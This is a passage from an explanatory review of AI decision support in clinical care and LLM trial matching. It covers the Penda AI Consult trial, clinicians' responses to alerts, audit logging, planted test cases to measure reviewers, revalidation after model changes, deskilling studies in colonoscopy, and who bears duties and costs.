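The colours are informative, but physicians still found a diagnostic error in about one in five green visits and a treatment error in one in three. The colour made no difference for the choice of tests. These rates are uncertain because two physicians who judged the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Even so, clinicians who take green as confirmation that the plan is right are trusting it too much.

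### The randomized trial at Penda

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult helps patients. They randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

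Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the facility and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that WEMU reports is the adjusted estimate, and the raw count was slightly higher with AI.

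The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

There were 33 serious adverse events, of which 27 were hospital admissions and six were deaths. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. In the analysed groups, 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. These results are reassuring about common harms, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare ones.

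### Why the earlier study looked better

In their 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits, Korom and colleagues reported that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the system uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the 2026 trial, but Penda staff co-wrote both papers.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
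|---|---|---|
| Quality judged from the notes | Fewer diagnostic and treatment errors | More appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans |
| Patient outcome with AI | 3.8% not feeling better | 2.2% treatment failure |
| Patient outcome without AI | 4.3% not feeling better | 2.0% treatment failure |
| Median visit with AI | 16.4 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Median visit without AI | 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes |
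| Encouragement to act on alerts | Coaching, feedback and recognition | No added incentives |

Both studies found better notes with AI Consult, and neither found a clear difference in patient outcomes, so their results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so many errors have no effect that a follow-up call can detect.

Better notes can also make care look more improved than it is. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and in the 2026 trial they could copy its suggestions into the record. A physician who sees only the record may credit the clinician with thoroughness the patient never experienced. The appropriateness of antibiotic prescriptions did not clearly change in the trial, although spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run.

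Coaching probably explains part of the difference. During the first month of the 2025 rollout, clinicians received training but no active encouragement. Treatment errors were only 4.3% lower in the AI group, which could be due to chance. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Over the following weeks, treatment errors were 12.7% lower in the AI group. The 2026 trial added no such incentives.

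The trial also began in the same network four days after the 2025 rollout ended. Some clinicians in its control group had probably used AI Consult for weeks and learned what it tends to flag. That would have improved the care they gave without the tool and narrowed the gap between the groups.

### How ignored alerts weaken the check

A model that checks a clinician prevents an error only if it flags the error and the clinician then corrects it:

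share of errors prevented = share flagged × share of flagged errors corrected

If the model flags 60% of errors and clinicians correct half of those, 30% of errors are prevented. If clinicians corrected 80% of the flagged errors, that would rise to 48%. The model would have to flag 96% of errors to match that if clinicians still ignored half of the alerts. For a hospital in this position, persuading clinicians to respond may be easier than finding a much better model.

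At the start of Penda's 2025 rollout, 35% to 40% of visits with clinicians who could see the model's alerts ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as for clinicians who could not see them. After technical improvements and coaching, the figure fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other. The share of visits whose first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before the model flagged them.

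An infant in the AI group who had vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The case had triggered several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. At that early stage of the rollout, red alerts did not always appear, and the reviewers could not tell whether the clinician saw these.

In the 2026 trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Even if those cases included every one in which the clinician followed the advice fully, the panel still considered about 65% of departures from it unjustified.

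Most of the alerts were sound, so false alarms alone can't explain this. Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the warning came too late. Others complained that the model recommended drugs they did not have, or that it flagged injections even when they had noted that the patient could not keep tablets down. The panel may also have judged some clinicians too harshly, because it saw the notes but not the patient.

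In the automation bias trials with written cases, physicians accepted too much bad advice, whereas clinicians at Penda more often failed to act on good advice. One likely reason is that Penda's clinicians had already made a decision when the alert appeared, and acting on the alert meant more work with a patient waiting.

### What trial matching can borrow

Experience with drafted messages suggests that trial-matching software should make its output easy to reject. For example, a coordinator could discard the model's answer on one criterion and search the chart for that criterion alone. A quick review of a drafted message is defensible because the clinician knows the patient, but trial matching can't rely on that knowledge. If a hospital uses an LLM to draft trial invitations, the person who approves them should know the patient, because a misleading promise would reach the patient directly.

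Scout answers specific questions from the whole record and cites its sources, which would suit criteria that one document can settle. A judge like GPT-4.1 would need a stricter threshold for flagging claims, because GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about 6% of the supported claims in Duke's manual sample. If it made errors at that rate on each of 13 criteria, independently, more than half of the patients with 13 correct answers would have at least one false flag. The Duke trial also provides no evidence about patients missing from a list, because someone had already chosen every chart.

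Penda's design fits best at enrolment. After the investigator has confirmed that Ruth qualifies, a model could search her chart once more and interrupt only if it finds a conflicting fact, such as the note about her spinal radiotherapy. This search could take an hour instead of three seconds, so the hospital could use a slower, more thorough model than Penda did. The alert should arrive before anyone gives Ruth a date for her first dose, since Penda's clinicians found it hard to reverse a plan they had already explained.

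In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, between 37 and 54 eventually enrolled. If the model raised a false alarm for a fifth of them, someone would have to reread 7 to 11 charts. At ten minutes each, that would take less than two hours.

The same design is much weaker at prescreening. At Penda, a clinician examines every patient, but in prescreening usually nobody makes a decision about a patient whom the matching software does not flag, so a second model has no human decision to check. A hospital could run the second model on the 9,330 unflagged patients, but a 5% false alarm rate would add about 470 charts, or 78 hours of reading, to find at most the 20 eligible patients among them.

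## Monitoring the system and its reviewers after launch

A check that works at launch can weaken later, when a vendor updates the model, doctors write their notes differently or coordinators get used to accepting suggestions. The coordinator's screen may look the same, so a hospital can detect the change only if it records each review and tests its reviewers from time to time.

### What to record

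According to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, an inspector should be able to see the model's version, evidence, answer and any correction, as well as who reviewed the output, what the final decision was and what entered the trial's documents. To judge whether the review works, the hospital also needs the prompt version, the reviewer's reason, the time spent and the result of formal screening. For Ruth's radiotherapy criterion, the record might look like this.

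| Item | Ruth's entry | How the hospital can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Model 3.2, prompt 7 | To find other patients affected by the same fault |
| Cited passage | Letter of 12 June | To see whether the search or the reasoning failed |
| Software's answer | Not excluded | To count errors |
| Reviewer's decision | Changed to excluded unless the first dose moves | To calculate how often reviewers change answers |
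| Reason | Note of 21 June records a second course | To check the correction |
| Time spent | 14 minutes | To notice reviews too short for a search |
| Formal screening | Passed after the team moved the dose | To find errors that reached a later step |

The hospital has to store the output itself, because a generative model may answer differently if someone runs it again on the same chart.

A failed formal screening is hard to interpret without knowing its cause. If Ruth fails because a new scan shows that her cancer has spread to her brain, the coordinator could not have known. If she fails because of a note that was already in her chart, both the software and the coordinator missed it. Screening results also cover only patients whom someone put forward, so the hospital still has to audit the charts that the software excluded.

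Some AI use is never logged. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* describes a hypothetical coordinator who pastes part of a patient's record into a public chatbot and gets a plausible summary that leaves out an exclusion criterion. The sponsor later notices the mismatch, but the site cannot find out which model the coordinator used or what text they entered. The review suggests that such unapproved use may be the most common failure. It recommends clear rules and an approved tool for the same tasks, since staff are more likely to follow rules when complying is easier than working around them.

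### What a low override rate can hide

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. With e again the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those corrected and f the share of correct outputs overturned:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Two hospitals can have the same override rate for opposite reasons, as in this invented example.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Good model, attentive reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers |
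|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 16 (80%) | 16 (16%) |
| Correct outputs overturned | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Errors left | 9 | 89 |

A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking its output. Qian proposes the override rate as one measure of how much work oversight creates. It is useful for that, but it doesn't show which of these changes has happened at a given hospital.

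A very short review time rules out a search of the chart, but a long one is weaker evidence that the coordinator did search it, since they may have left the chart open while answering the phone.

### Planting cases with known answers

A hospital can measure d directly by giving reviewers known errors. Someone takes a chart on which two careful readers have agreed, changes one of the software's answers so that it is wrong, and puts the case into a coordinator's queue. One planted case could cite Ruth's letter of 12 June and leave out the note of 21 June, to test whether coordinators search beyond the citation. Staff should know that planted cases exist but not which ones. A person outside the review has to withdraw each case before anyone acts on it.

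If 20 errors were planted, the attentive reviewers in the table would catch about 16 and the inattentive ones about three, so even a small test can tell apart two hospitals with identical override rates.

Smaller differences need more cases. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, an estimated detection rate of 70%. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives the 95% confidence interval as:

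(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.70, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 48% to 85%. The hospital can reject a claim that its reviewers catch 90% of errors, because reviewers with that catch rate would catch 14 or fewer out of 20 only about 1% of the time. It can also rule out that its reviewers accept nearly everything, but it cannot say with confidence that they catch more than half of the errors. If the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, between about 7 and 26 of them would get past review.

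The interval is also too wide to show whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers overturn 4% of the correct ones, they have to catch more than 76% of the errors to reduce the total, and 76% lies inside the interval. The hospital would also need its own estimate of f, which it could get by asking a second reader to check every override.

If the same reviewers caught 17 of 20 planted cases in the next quarter, the improvement could easily be due to chance. With 70 caught out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 78%. But reviewing 100 planted cases at 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours, plus the time to prepare them. Pooling results from five coordinators would reach that number sooner, though a good average could mask one careless reviewer's poor results.

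Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Copying the pattern of errors found at formal screening or in audits would make them more realistic. Planting too many could also make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are, as in the experiments on automation bias. Adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 outputs from the good model would double the number of errors its reviewers see.

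### When to validate again

*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* argues that a site should validate the whole workflow, including the source data, the reviewer and the procedure for doubtful cases, because many failures arise where the model interacts with these parts. In its scheme, a new tool first runs alongside the existing process. The site and the sponsor agree on acceptable error rates before testing, and if the tool later exceeds them, it returns to pilot conditions. The site also defines in advance when it would suspend the tool, such as after declining performance, a security incident or an unvalidated model change.

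When a vendor changes the model, the hospital can run the new version on a stored set of charts with known answers. This takes little staff time because experts have already read the charts. Someone should compare the two versions' answers one by one, since a new model can fix five old errors and introduce five others without changing overall accuracy. The hospital should also repeat the planted cases, because a model that makes fewer errors but explains them more persuasively could lower the share that reviewers catch.

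A protocol amendment can change the right answer even if the model and the chart stay the same. Suppose an amendment lengthens the wait after palliative radiotherapy to bone from 14 days to 21. Ruth finished her second course on 20 June, so her earliest first dose would move from 4 July to 11 July. The hospital would have to rerun that criterion for everyone it had already screened. If an amendment relaxes a criterion, the rerun must include patients the software rejected, because some may now qualify.

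A new note template can cause errors in a model that used to work well. If the template fills in "no previous radiotherapy" unless the doctor changes it, the model may treat the default as a fact. The stored test charts would not reveal this error because they are in the old format, so the hospital needs a fresh sample of charts that use the new template.

Hospitals should also recheck the system when it is used for a new group of patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, developers tested the systems behind the best evidence mainly on English-language records from a few centres. A hospital that adds a clinic with another language, or just its own abbreviations, cannot assume the old results still hold. Some checks should also run on a schedule, because the patients a clinic sees can change gradually.

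Someone also has to keep the list of trials current. In *Development and Evaluation of a Human-in-the-Loop Data Curation Training Program* (2026), ten undergraduates compiled 2,503 cancer trial entries from five Californian centres over ten months, with peer review and checks by programme leads. They found that centres reported eligibility and recruitment status inconsistently. The study shows that people without clinical training can do this work under supervision, but it did not measure how accurate their entries were.

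### Checks on particular groups of patients

An overall detection rate can hide a group for which the software performs poorly, such as patients with thin records. Suppose a hospital learns of 200 eligible patients in a year through doctors' referrals and audits, and the software had found 180 of them (90%). Of the 200 patients, 180 speak English and 20 need an interpreter. The software found 164 of the English speakers (91%) and 16 of those who need an interpreter (80%).

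The 11-point gap is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the smaller group runs from 58% to 92%. The software may work equally well for both groups, or it may miss four in ten of the patients who need an interpreter. Reliably detecting a true gap of this size would take roughly 100 patients in the smaller group, or about five years at this hospital. The MAPS-LLM trial had the same difficulty with its Hispanic patients.

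Testing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital tests ten groups that do not differ, using the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the tests are independent). A hospital that reports "no significant difference" for a group of 20 has learned very little about whether that group differs.

The hospital can make better use of small numbers by reading all four missed charts and looking for a shared cause, such as letters that the software could not process. It can also pool results with other hospitals that use the same system, and compare how often the model answers "not enough information" in each group. Every screened patient contributes to that figure, so a difference would show up much sooner. This comparison would reveal sparse records but not cases where the model was confident but wrong, so the audit of excluded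 charts should deliberately include more patients from small groups.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill to work alone

People who rely on software may also get worse at the task. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so doctors continued to work both with and without it.

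The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI system arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma or cancer were still 31% lower. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

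The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and they acknowledge that the large falls at the two centres with the best initial results may partly be a return to normal.

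Two other results weaken the case for lost skill. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after the change as before. When they used AI in the second period, they found adenomas or cancers in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Results for small groups were again uninformative. Among the 32 patients with a positive stool blood test, detection fell by 20.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 56.2 points to a rise of 14.7.

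Three of the study's researchers called it hypothesis-generating in a published reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply redirect their attention when a tool takes over part of a task. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong.

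A later trial did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI, then fell to 36.3% afterward. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the change from before to after was not distinguishable from chance in either group.

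The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm and could have missed a modest decline. They describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that the doctors may have improved with experience over the three years. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. This evidence is reason enough to measure doctors' skill, but it is too limited to conclude that AI erodes it.

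Coordinators who only review suggestions might be at greater risk of losing skills than these doctors. A doctor using AI still examines the whole bowel, while a coordinator can check a citation without searching the chart. The coordinator would keep practising how to interpret a passage but not how to find one, and new staff might never learn how to find one. The hospital would notice the lost skill during an outage, and would also have fewer people able to audit excluded charts or catch evidence the software left out. This is an inference from how the work is organised, since colonoscopy is too different from chart review to settle the question.

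van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, likewise includes requirements for maintaining competence. A research team could give each coordinator four charts a month to screen unaided, which would take about 80 minutes. If the charts came from those the software had excluded, with some known eligible patients mixed in, the same hours would serve both practice and the audit. The team should test everyone before launch, because unaided screeners can miss many eligible patients too, as in San Antonio.

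### Who does the work and who pays

In late 2025, City of Hope, an American network of cancer hospitals, began using HopeLLM across its sites to summarise records and match patients to trials. The network built the system by training open-source models on cancer data. City of Hope's technology chief says it compares the system's results side by side with human reviews, monitors continuously for bias, makes recommendations traceable and leaves final decisions to licensed clinicians (Schell, 2026, *AI Trial Matching Comes Of Age At City Of Hope*). The article gives no error rates, override rates or results by patient group, so an outsider cannot tell whether these checks would expose inattentive reviewers.

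Two proposals from 2026 give more detail about who should do what: the framework for trial sites in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, and Qian's LLM-Embedded Clinical Recruitment Architecture (LECRA), which treats recruitment as a system of people, software and costs.

| Duty | Readiness framework | LECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the tool locally | The site tests it and the sponsor accepts the report | No named role |
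| First screening decision | Site staff, with the investigator accountable | Coordinator or research staff, helped by the model |
| Deciding ambiguous cases | The investigator remains accountable | Clinician or qualified trial reviewer |
| Resolving conflicts between model and reviewer | The site sets an escalation procedure | Lead reviewer or multidisciplinary group |
| Confirming that reviews took place | Contract research organisation, which runs trial work for the sponsor | No named role |
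| Reporting model updates | Vendor | No named role |
| Suspending the tool | The site, when it meets an agreed trigger | Stop rules, but no named role |

The readiness framework divides duties between organisations, while LECRA focuses on decisions within the recruitment team, so a hospital could use both. The readiness framework is more useful when a sponsor supplies the software, because it tells the site to secure, before first use, the right to suspend the tool. LECRA is more useful when a coordinator disagrees with a model's output about Ruth and nobody knows who should decide.

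Some of the readiness framework's rules need interpretation. It requires people to review every output on eligibility but allows sampling for lower-impact tasks. It lists "eligibility support" as high impact and "prescreening lists" as moderate, and trial matching could fit either label. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, reviewing the 670 flagged charts takes 112 hours, while reviewing every output takes 1,667, so the software saves time only if its task is labeled as prescreening. The framework also allows no ineligible participants in the screening log during a pilot. Formal screening exists partly to find ineligible people, so this limit seems workable only for errors that someone could have found in the chart.

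Neither proposal quantifies its costs. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that most trial contracts have no budget line for local validation, training, extra checking or monitoring, and expects sites to skip work that nobody funds or takes responsibility for. Qian adds the costs of staff retraining, incident reviews, audit logs and privacy safeguards, and argues that a larger operation benefits only if these costs grow more slowly than the savings. A model adapted to one hospital may fit that hospital's records better but costs more to maintain and is harder to replace, while a general cloud model may need more checking.

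The readiness framework and LECRA are also untested. The framework was developed without a site trial or systematic consultation with site staff, sponsors or regulators, and Qian presents LECRA as a set of propositions for future studies.

Whether the software saves a site time overall depends on how many patients the site screens. Suppose validation, training and monitoring take 400 hours a year regardless of volume, and the software saves nine minutes per patient after review. A site would need to screen about 2,700 patients a year to break even. A community hospital that screens 500 would spend 400 hours to save 75. Under the readiness framework, small sites should keep to lower-impact uses unless the sponsor takes on the documentation, training and monitoring. The sponsor would then be checking a tool that helps to fill its own trial.
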